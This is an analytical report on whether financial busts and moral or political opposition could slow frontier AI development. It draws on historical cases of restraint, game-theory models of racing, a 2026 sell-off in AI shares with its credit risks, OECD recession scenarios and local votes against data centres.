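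Frontier developers today are vulnerable to the same kind of competition that ruined Lisp machine makers, since open-weight models offer nearly the same capability for less money. But these developers have far more customers than the AI companies of the 1980s. Disappointment would probably slow their revenue growth before it reduced their revenue, though slower growth could still be enough to stop the expansion.

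### The Asilomar pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease or antibiotic resistance. Scientists appear to have respected the request. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment, but that a few dangerous experiments should remain off limits.

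The full pause lasted about seven months. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them considerably over the following years, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared. Genentech, founded in 1976, produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. Any delay to the technology was short compared with the decades people have used it.

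Conditions were unusually favourable for a pause, and none of them holds for frontier AI. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and no industry had yet invested in the results.

### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

The refusal to clone humans has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Many countries soon banned attempts to clone a child, and nobody has presented a verified case since. Technical difficulty was part of the reason at first, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. But Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that technical difficulty alone no longer explains the absence of human clones.

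Researchers have also mostly avoided heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and a court in China sentenced him to three years in prison. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) takes the widespread avoidance of gene editing as evidence that countries can converge on restraint without a treaty. Genetic improvement of humans might make a country more competitive, but governments with very different political systems have barely pursued it.

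The temptation to edit human embryos may be smaller than it looks. A country that did so would wait about twenty years for the first edited children to become adults, and most parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already choose an unaffected embryo. An AI model, by contrast, can earn money within months of being trained.

The restraint is also narrow, which shows that a moral objection to one use of a technology can leave the rest of its development almost untouched. Researchers continued to edit genes in adult patients, where the changes are not inherited, and British regulators approved the first such treatment in 2023.

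### Nuclear power

The United States slowed nuclear power without banning it. Local protests stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and the protest groups later grew into a national movement. The movement did not defeat nuclear power in national politics, but rising costs nearly ended construction. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, found that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Regulators had tightened the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Since 1978, American utilities have started and finished only two reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

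Safety fears were only one cause. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973 and interest rates rose, which hurt any plant that took a decade to build. Utilities also cancelled coal plants. AI Impacts could not determine whether activists deliberately used regulation to raise costs or whether regulators had no incentive to get plants built.

Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power was more openly political. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, the government set a date for closing all its reactors, and the last ones shut in April 2023. A study cited by AI Impacts estimated that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion a year. Italy closed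 its four plants by 1990, after voters rejected nuclear power in a referendum following the Chernobyl disaster. In 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to return to it.

Refusing to use a technology can also stop it from improving. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that costs usually fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, three doublings reduce them to 51% of the original and ten reduce them to 11%. In many countries, nuclear power stopped expanding after few doublings, while solar and wind power kept growing. AI developers can improve a model before selling it, so their progress may depend less on deployment, but if people refused to use their models, they would still lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

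High costs and moral resistance can become weaker obstacles when someone needs a technology badly enough. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Microsoft and Google have signed agreements to buy power from reopened nuclear plants at Three Mile Island and in Iowa because their AI data centres need the electricity.

### Whether rivalry defeats restraint

Grace, who works at AI Impacts, wrote her essay against the view that slowing AI is too radical or unrealistic to consider. She listed many valuable technologies that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons. For instance, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although these bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year. She also argued that economic pressure is often weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould could kill bacteria, but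 nobody seriously tried to turn this into a drug until 1939.

Critics reply that AI is different because countries and companies are competing to build it. Grace describes one version of this objection, from the writer Scott Alexander, that campaigns for caution in AI would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, so more reckless developers would build it first.

Grace answered with three simple games. Each of two players owns 10 units of wealth and can build powerful AI at a cost of 1 unit. In the first game, an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In the second, any attempt to build destroys both players' wealth. In the third, the chance of destruction is 50%, and otherwise the outcome is the same as in the first game. The table gives one player's average result.

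| Who builds | Arms race | Certain destruction | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both players | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In an arms race, each player does better by building whatever the rival does, but if destruction is certain, building is always worse. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each player does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to start building if both expect restraint.

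The thresholds between these outcomes follow from the same numbers. If the chance of destruction is $p$, building alone is worth

$$9(1-p) - 11p = 9 - 20p$$

This is positive when $p$ is below 45%, so a player would then build even if the rival held back. If the rival builds, joining in is worth $-1 - 10p$ and holding back is worth $-10$, so joining is better unless $p$ exceeds 90%.

Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% to 10%. That is low enough to favour building in this game. But the payoffs are invented, and Grace notes that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If each player lost 100 units from destruction instead of 10, the 45% threshold would fall to about 8%. The 90% threshold would stay the same, because a rival that builds creates the danger whether or not anyone joins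 it.

The argument therefore depends on whether each side believes the other will hold back, and on whether both sides agree about the danger. A developer that thinks the chance of disaster is 1% will want to build even if its rivals think it is 50%.

Grace also built a model in which safety research helps rivals. In one example, a developer that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of building advanced AI first, but half of that work benefits its reckless competitor. Safety is still the better choice because the developer cares more about making the competitor's AI safe than about winning with an unsafe one. This result depends on the competitor using the research, which a company in a hurry might not do.

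Nuclear weapons are the strongest historical case for the critics. Scientists found the first signs of nuclear fission in December 1938. By April 1939, Germany had banned uranium exports and held a secret meeting on military uses, and Japan had begun its own study, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep fission research secret, with little clear success.

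After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one of the 43 works that Hatz reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). In that work's account, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after both superpowers had the weapons to destroy each other and a common interest in keeping other countries from getting them. In another work in the review, Toby Ord argues that leaks would keep rival AI developers close behind even if the leader's security were as strict as the Manhattan Project's.

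Countries that take fewer precautions than their rivals do not always gain an advantage. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* reports that these vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. But the leading Chinese AI developers are much closer to the frontier than Russian and Chinese vaccine developers were, so an American pause would give them a better chance to catch up.

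Commercial incentives are probably stronger in AI too. A reader commenting on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* pointed out that a company can train and sell an AI model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, while nuclear power takes much longer to pay off. Policymakers therefore have more to lose by restricting AI. AI Impacts acknowledged that society might have gained hundreds of billions of dollars from the technologies in its own cases, but that no single company could have collected most of that gain, so the temptation people resisted may have been much smaller.

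A rule on AI could also be harder to enforce than one on nuclear power, because a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine, while a nuclear power station under construction is easy to recognise. A single sufficiently powerful AI system might also be enough to cause a global disaster, whereas two power stations are only roughly twice as dangerous as one.

### How the choice of cases affects the lesson

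These cases can't show how often moral objections stop a valuable technology. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for technologies that people seem to have resisted, so the collection includes few failed attempts at restraint. By October 2023, the group had investigated three cases in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering, which would deliberately cool the climate, and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many others, including genetically modified crops, as plausible but not investigated.

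A longer list of cases would still not show how often serious opposition delays or stops a technology. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies. Maas listed about 160 candidates, many of which needed further study. Even if all 160 were genuine, they could be 80% of 200 technologies that faced serious opposition or 8% of 2,000. Some may also have failed for ordinary reasons, such as high costs or a better alternative.

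The record of investment busts has the opposite bias, because people tend to remember the manias that ended badly. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) describes a British railway boom in the 1830s that was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. Share prices collapsed at first, but several years later people concluded that investors had given up too early.

The common claim that a technology survives its bust also suffers from selection bias. Writers choose railways and the internet as examples because both became important. Airships, which AI Impacts lists among abandoned technologies, are a less encouraging precedent.

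Comparing countries that faced the same choice avoids part of this problem. France, Italy and Germany could all use nuclear power in the 1980s. Italy gave it up after Chernobyl and Germany after Fukushima, while France continued to get about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. This suggests that political decisions, as well as technical or economic limits, determined where nuclear power spread, and that when one country gives up a technology, its neighbours may not follow, even if they have seen the same accidents.

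## Economic scenarios of a recession tied to AI investment

A recession could reduce AI investment by making customers, investors and lenders more cautious. A fall in AI investment could also help cause a recession, because builders and equipment makers would lose orders and households that own AI shares would feel poorer. Lenders who financed data centres might also make losses and then lend less to everyone else.

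Two numbers determine how strongly such a downturn would feed on itself. Let $a$ be the percentage by which US output falls when AI investment falls by 1%, and $b$ the percentage by which companies cut AI investment when output falls by 1%. Each round of cuts is then $ab$ times as large as the one before, so an initial cut eventually grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-ab}$$

Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, estimated in November 2026 that a 10% drop in AI spending would take about 0.1% off US growth, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). Slower growth could then reduce AI spending further. If each 1% taken off growth cut AI spending by another 5%, which is only a guess, the original 10% drop would grow to about 10.5%, so this feedback would hardly matter.

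Falling share prices could make a cut in AI investment much larger. Capital Economics also estimated that a 20% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would reduce output by about 1%. If every 10% cut in AI investment came with such a fall in share prices, $a$ would be 0.11 and the initial 10% cut would grow to 22%.

The energy crisis of 2026 partly tested how AI investment responds to trouble elsewhere in the economy. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, oil and gas prices surged, and central banks raised interest rates. The OECD, an organisation of 38 industrialised countries, noted in its December forecast that AI investment had continued anyway. But world output was still set to grow 3.2% in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026), so the AI boom has not yet been through a recession.

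### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI shares began to fall soon after the Nasdaq composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026. The table uses figures from CNA (2026), The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) and *AI Stocks Have Crashed, Now What?* (2026) from Cabot Wealth, an investment newsletter.

| Index or company | Fall | Measured from | Date in 2026 |
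|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 17% (20% at its lowest that day) | Early October record | 25 November |
| Philadelphia index of chip companies | 43% | June record | 25 November |
| Alphabet | 35% | Level at mid-year | 25 November |
| Broadcom | 41% | Highest price of 2026 | 25 November |
| Oracle | Over 60% | June high | Late November |
| CoreWeave | About 74% | Highest price | November |

CoreWeave and Oracle, which borrow heavily to build data centres, fell much further than Alphabet, which has a large advertising business. Investors moved some money into healthcare and retail shares, several of which reached their highest prices of the year in November. Households with a mixture of shares therefore lost less than the AI figures suggest.

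Several events made the sell-off worse. On 5 November, two days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% because investors expected more regulation and slower, more expensive data-centre construction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned a week later. In the week of 16 November, the Nasdaq fell 10%, its worst week since 2020, and Nvidia fell 23% (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). The board reinstated Huang on 23 November and Nvidia's shares rebounded, but they dropped another 8.5% two days later.

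The decline began in early October, before the elections and Huang's resignation, so neither can have started it. Neoclouds were already under pressure from their debts. Interest rates were another lasting cause. US inflation was 3.8% by the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, above its 2% target, and ten-year government bonds yielded almost 5%.

Higher interest rates reduce the value of companies whose profits lie far in the future. At an interest rate of 4%, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth $68 today, and at 5% it is worth $61, a loss of 9%. The same increase reduces the value of a profit due in two years by only 2%.

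Until December, the bad news was more about interest rates, politics and debt than about sales. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and the server maker Dell had raised its annual forecast for the third time in 2026.

Then the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3%*. Customers had responded weakly to its latest model, GPT-6.2. The $50 billion figure comes from unnamed sources and conflicts with the nearly $70 billion Axios reported in September, unless the two measured revenue differently. On 4 December the Nasdaq composite fell about 2%, and South Korea's main share index fell 5.2%.

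OpenAI had also scaled back its fundraising plans, seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion after first aiming for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Even at the lower valuation, raising $20 billion would dilute existing shareholders by only about 1.6%.

The stalled revenue is a bigger problem than the smaller funding round. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that spending tripled in 2027, as it did in 2026, and revenue stayed at $50 billion, OpenAI would need at least $100 billion from other sources. That is five times what it was trying to raise. The company says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. If most of this is cash, OpenAI could cover the gap for about a year.

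Anthropic was in a stronger position because it had just sold shares to the public and already had the money. The shares began trading on 19 November and fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, 11% below the offering price, but the fall cost Anthropic nothing immediately. If it later had to sell new shares at that lower price, it would raise 11% less, equivalent to about one month's compute growth for a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year.

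As of 4 December, no hyperscaler appeared to have cut its planned capital spending. A few large companies intended to spend about $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Among the big suppliers, Nvidia showed the clearest sign of caution. It had invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centres, but said it would now be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

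### Debt and circular financing

Credit default swaps insure lenders against a borrower's default, and their prices show how differently lenders view AI companies. The buyer pays a yearly premium, quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percent of the insured debt. On 22 October, five-year insurance on Meta's debt cost a record 115 basis points, according to Ma (2026), in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*. Insurance on CoreWeave's cost 1,145, about ten times as much.

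A simple formula turns these premiums into a chance of default. If $s$ is the yearly premium and $R$ is the share of the debt that lenders would recover, then the chance of default within five years is roughly

$$1 - e^{-5s/(1-R)}$$

Under the common assumption that lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, October premiums on credit default swaps imply a 9% chance of default for Meta and 61% for CoreWeave. The true chances are probably lower, because sellers of the swaps also charge for taking on the risk. These premiums predate the worst of the sell-off. By 25 November, swap prices for CoreWeave, Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX had reached new records.

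On the same day, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%. New lenders would want a similar return, although the interest payments on bonds CoreWeave has already sold are fixed. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, the owner of a one-gigawatt data centre that lasts five years needs $10.9 billion a year if investors want a 10% return and $13.1 billion if they want 18%. At the higher return, the neocloud would have to charge about 20% more for its chips.

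By the same calculation, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates adds only a little over 2% to the cost of compute, so an ordinary rate rise by the Federal Reserve would hardly slow AI by making borrowing more expensive. A refusal to lend would do much more damage, since a neocloud that cannot borrow has to stop ordering chips. Companies also often repay old loans with new ones, so even a solvent company can default if nobody will lend to it when a loan falls due.

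Financial ties between AI companies could spread financial trouble from one to another. The OECD, as quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026), describes "complex circular financing arrangements" in which AI companies invest in, lend to and buy from one another. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips from the chipmaker. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, it also reports $7 billion of profit.

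If the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses only $3 billion in cash, because its $10 billion came back as sales. Its shareholders may lose far more. If they valued the chipmaker at 20 times its yearly profit, the $7 billion in profit added $140 billion to its market value, and that gain would disappear along with the orders.

Torsten Slok of Apollo found that venture capital funds back 80% of the companies in the top 1% of AI spenders, so many of these companies probably pay for AI with investors' money. In past US recessions, the money invested in early-stage companies fell by 39%. If such companies provided a third of an AI developer's revenue and cut their AI spending by the same 39%, the developer would lose 13% of its revenue.

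Slok went further and argued that an extra unit of compute costs more to produce than it is worth to users. If he is right, customers will not pay prices that cover the cost of new data centres. Anthropic's accounts are evidence against this, since its customers paid far more in the first half of 2026 than the cost of the compute that served them. Slok could reply that many of those customers were spending venture capital. OpenAI's two months of stalled revenue support his view better, but one disappointing model could also explain such a short stall at a single company.

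### AI's share of US growth

Estimates of AI's share of recent US economic growth commonly range from about a quarter to two-thirds, mostly because they differ in what they count. GDP measures what a country produces, so an imported chip adds nothing to US GDP when a data centre buys it. Statisticians count the purchase as investment but subtract the same amount as an import.

The OECD expected the US economy to grow 2.5% in 2026. Hyperscalers were set to double their spending to around $800 billion, an increase of $400 billion, or about 1.25% of US output. The table shows how AI's share of growth varies with the method of counting.

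| What the estimate includes | Percentage points of growth in 2026 | Share of 2.5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics' estimate for AI investment | 0.3 | 12% |
| The same, plus spending by people whose shares have risen | 0.8 | 32% |
| The whole increase in hyperscalers' spending | 1.25 | 50% |
| The whole increase, plus spending by people whose shares have risen | 1.75 | 70% |

The first row is much lower than the third, probably because most of the extra money buys foreign hardware. Higher chip prices and data centres abroad explain some of the difference too, since neither adds to real US output. The third and fourth rows therefore overstate how much the United States would lose if the spending stopped.

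The wealth effect, in which shareholders spend more as their stocks rise, is also only partly due to AI. The S&P 500 nearly doubled in three years, and Capital Economics credited the wealth effect with about half a percentage point of growth in 2026, but some of that effect came from companies with little connection to AI.

Estimates also depend on which goods are counted as AI. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. The category includes ordinary office computers and business software, and he did not subtract imports. Furman noted that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown faster. He guessed that this might have made up for about half of the lost growth.

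CBS News reported that Federal Reserve researchers had attributed roughly 20% of US GDP to AI-related spending over the preceding year. The researchers almost certainly meant 20% of the growth in GDP, which would be about half a percentage point. Twenty percent of GDP itself would be more than $6 trillion, about eight times the $800 billion that the same article gives for the hyperscalers.

### The official scenarios

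The OECD published its *Economic Outlook* on 4 December 2026. In its main forecast, the world economy grows 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to the Taiwanese report *AI牽動…OECD上修全球經濟成長率預測 仍藏隱憂* (UDN, 2026). (The Straits Times gives 3% for 2027, but UDN lists that as the September forecast.) The US economy grows 2.4% in 2027 and 2.2% in 2028, partly because AI investment offsets the effects of expensive energy and tighter credit.

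In the OECD's downside scenario, share prices crash, investors demand more compensation for risk, and energy stays expensive. World growth would be 2.6% in 2027, 0.7 percentage points below the main forecast, and 2.7% in 2028, 0.6 points below it. World output in 2028 would be about 1.3% lower than in the main forecast.

The scenario combines an AI crash with high energy prices, so an AI crash alone should have a smaller effect than many headlines suggested. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, called it "a pretty doom and gloom scenario" and said it was not a prediction for the next year. Individual countries can also be in recession while the world economy grows on average.

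The OECD worries mainly that profits will arrive too slowly. In most of the countries it surveyed, between 60% and 75% of adults use AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it every day for work. Most companies that have adopted AI have not reorganised their work around it. The OECD also describes a better outcome, in which energy supplies recover sooner and AI raises productivity by more than the 0.2% to 0.6% it assumes.

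According to Croucher, the European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review* found that free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had turned negative in 2026 for most US hyperscalers. They were increasingly borrowing to fill the gap, and some of the debt was off their balance sheets. A company can do this by having a separate entity borrow the money and build the data centre, which the company then rents. Investors may not notice how much the company owes until it struggles to pay the rent.

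The bank warned that a boom financed by debt could end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. It acknowledged that the hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept up with expectations so far.

The bank cites forecasts that the largest US technology companies could invest $5.5 trillion by 2030. If this total covers 2026 to 2030, and the companies spend $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, that leaves $3.7 trillion for the last three years, and spending would grow only about 11% a year after 2027. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, purchases of computing power would grow about 1.4-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in 2026. Growth in computing power would therefore slow considerably even under these forecasts, which assume no crash.

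Capital Economics is more pessimistic and expects the level of AI investment to fall in 2028. Its chief North America economist, Stephen Brown, argued that major AI companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s to sustain current spending, which he considered very unlikely. The break-even example in the accounts section gives a similar figure. If companies invest $1 trillion a year and data centres last five years, five years' worth of investment is in use at once. If each year's worth has to earn $450 billion, the total is $2.25 trillion.

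Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of roughly $118 billion in autumn 2026. If they had to bring in the whole $2 trillion a year by 2032, their revenue would have to grow about 60% a year for six years. Anthropic's revenue grew almost 60% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but OpenAI's was flat in October and November.

### Whether a crash would bring a recession

Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks an AI crash would almost certainly bring a recession, but Furman and Capital Economics disagree.

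Capital Economics expects the damage from an AI pullback to arrive slowly, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Brown argued that data centres take years to build and that developers have reason to finish them if demand keeps growing. Much of the hardware comes from abroad, so part of the loss would fall on Taiwan and South Korea instead of the United States. Technology companies have also hired few people during the boom, so they have fewer jobs to cut.

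His colleague Neil Shearing compared the AI boom with the dot-com and housing booms. American factories made more of the equipment in the dot-com boom than they do now, so its end hurt US production more. In the housing crisis, banks had borrowed heavily against their assets and could not absorb the losses. Shearing thinks both problems are smaller today.

We can use Capital Economics' estimates to work out how bad a crash would have to be to cause a recession. The table starts from the OECD's forecast for US growth in 2027 and assumes the forecast includes the current boosts from AI investment and share wealth. The first case combines a 10% fall in AI investment with a 20% fall in the S&P 500. The second extends the same estimates to a 30% fall in investment and a 40% fall in shares.

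| | Moderate crash | Severe crash |
|---|---|---|
| US growth in the OECD's main forecast for 2027 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Effect of lower AI investment | −0.4 points | −0.6 points |
| Effect of lower share prices | −1.0 points | −1.5 points |
| Growth that remains | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The investment effect in the moderate case is 0.4 points. The economy loses the 0.3 points that rising AI investment had been adding, and the fall in investment subtracts another 0.1.

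Neither crash causes a recession in these estimates, but the severe one comes close. The estimates omit two effects that could push growth below zero. People who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts other businesses, and lenders with losses on data centres may stop lending to healthy companies. The OECD warned that defaults could spread to private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) and to banks.

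The case for a recession also rests on governments having less room to respond than they had in 2001. That year, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. In early December 2026, with inflation at 3.8%, investors thought it might raise rates instead, even though the November jobs report had been weak. Governments had also run up large deficits to protect people from high energy prices. But a crash would reduce demand and probably inflation, making it easier for the Federal Reserve to cut rates later.

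Brown's argument that a slowdown would be gentle depends on demand for AI staying strong. He made it in early November, before the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. If customers lose interest, owners of unfinished data centres will have much less reason to finish them, and spending could fall faster than construction schedules suggest.

An AI crash on its own therefore seems more likely to cause a sharp slowdown than a recession. The risk of recession is considerably higher if the crash coincides with another shock, such as a further rise in oil prices, or if losses spread through the credit system.

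### What the scenarios mean for computing power

The OECD and Capital Economics scenarios measure losses in output and provide little information about AI capability. Capital Economics estimates, for example, that a 10% fall in AI investment would barely affect US growth, but such a fall would slow the growth of computing power a great deal.

The table compares two scenarios. In one, hyperscalers spend $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, then cut spending by 10% in 2028, in line with the decline that Capital Economics expects. This scenario uses their spending as a proxy for all buyers' spending and assumes that chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year. In the other, purchases of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Both scenarios start from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and don't subtract chips that wear out.

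| End of year | Purchases grow 2.5-fold a year | Investment slows, then falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 137 million | 107 million |
| 2028 | 345 million | 171 million |

By the end of 2028, the world would have half as much AI computing power as on the faster path, putting it about nine months behind. Most of the difference comes from slower growth in investment. Even if spending stayed at $1 trillion in 2028 instead of falling 10%, the total would be only about 178 million.

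The stock would grow 1.6-fold in 2028 instead of 2.5-fold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute for R&D kept growing at this slower rate, AI time horizons would eventually take about twice as long to double. The leading developers could postpone this slowdown by buying a larger share of the world's chips, if they could still afford them.

Croucher argues that a crash could hurt AI's investors without hurting AI, because it would direct money to projects that pay for themselves. This is plausible for companies that use AI, since they could rent cheap chips and existing models. It is less convincing for frontier development, where research takes a long time to pay off and each generation of models costs more than the last.

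A crash could also limit computing power after investors regained confidence. If TSMC or SK hynix postponed a new factory in 2027 because orders had weakened, developers might have plenty of chips in 2028 but too few in 2030.

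## Polls, votes and company pauses as evidence of moral obstacles

People can also slow AI development by refusing to permit it or take part in it. Some object because they think a sufficiently powerful AI system could escape human control and destroy humanity. Others expect to lose their jobs, or object that developers trained models on their books and pictures without asking. People near data centres complain about noise, water use and higher electricity bills.

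Legislators can act on these objections by passing a law, a town by refusing a building permit, employees by declining to do the work, and a company by choosing to hold back a model. The reason for an objection affects how much delay it can cause. If a town worries about electricity bills, a developer can pay for new power lines or build somewhere else. Neither would satisfy someone who thinks the model itself is too dangerous to train.

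Objections about jobs and copying have had little effect on frontier developers so far. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI in scripts, but their agreement did not restrict what AI companies could build. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about eight days of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so the settlement did not end that kind of training.

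### Opinion polls

Most Americans favour caution when pollsters ask about AI in general. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll of about 3,100 US adults, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a poll of 2,000 US adults in which 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it.

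The institute's 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing and people who want a permanent ban. No one in either poll was asked to give up anything they use, and the OECD's survey figures suggest that concern has not kept most adults from using AI.

Polls about data centres mostly measure attitudes to local construction. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) cites an August 2026 survey by the news site Heatmap, in which 75% of the public opposed data-centre development in their communities. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports two other polls. In one, by the Pew Research Center, six in ten adults said they would not be comfortable with a new data centre in their area. In the other, an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of Ohio adults opposed building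 data centres in their communities, and 57% supported legal restrictions and power caps on the largest ones.

Pew's figure for people who feel uncomfortable about a data centre is 15 points below Heatmap's figure for people who actively oppose one, even though discomfort would be expected to be more common than opposition. Differences in wording and sampling probably explain much of the gap, so small changes from one poll to the next mean little.

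The issue also seems to have influenced votes for Congress. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But a voter can call many things a major factor, and The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) lists the cost of living, groceries and health care among the biggest issues and notes that data centres alone did not decide the elections.

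### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose the more restrictive side in 40. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, reported this result in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gave the same result after officials had counted the votes on all 41 measures, though the counts were not yet certified.

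| What voters decided | Measures |
|---|---|
| To ban all data centres | 5 |
| To ban most data centres, or only large ones | 12 |
| To stop development for six months | 3 |
| To require voter approval, zoning or financial guarantees | 5 |
| To reject a rezoning, a site or a development agreement | 6 |
| To express opposition or refuse support, without legal force | 9 |

Other trackers counted between 44 and 47 measures, probably because they used different definitions. They agree that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people.

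Voters opposed data centres by wider margins than poll respondents did, even though people often express more concern to pollsters than they act on. In Ohio, where 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities, bans or restrictions passed with about two-thirds of the vote in Piqua, 80% in Trenton and 87% in Perry. Piqua's voters also removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project. Across all the measures, 77% of voters rejected data-centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). An activist group quoted in the article estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

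However, only 38 localities voted, and they were not typical. More than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives, which are most likely where residents are already angry about a particular project. A vote across a whole state would probably be closer. Ohio may provide a test, because campaigners want to put a statewide ban on data centres above 25 MW on the 2027 ballot.

### How much of the opposition is moral

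Most of the local opposition concerns money and living conditions. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people raised utility bills and data centres at almost every door he knocked on. In Ohio, residents told a reporter that they feared having to cut other spending if electricity prices kept rising, and complained about noise, pollution, water use and official secrecy, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reported that Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, said she did not oppose AI in general. Nearly 77% of voters in Upper Sandusky approved a ban.

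Some of the local objections are also moral. Mother Jones describes a long struggle against environmental racism, in which Black communities live with pollution from industries that mainly benefit others. Lower electricity bills would not answer this objection, but a developer could meet it without giving up any AI research, because it concerns where companies build and who gets a say.

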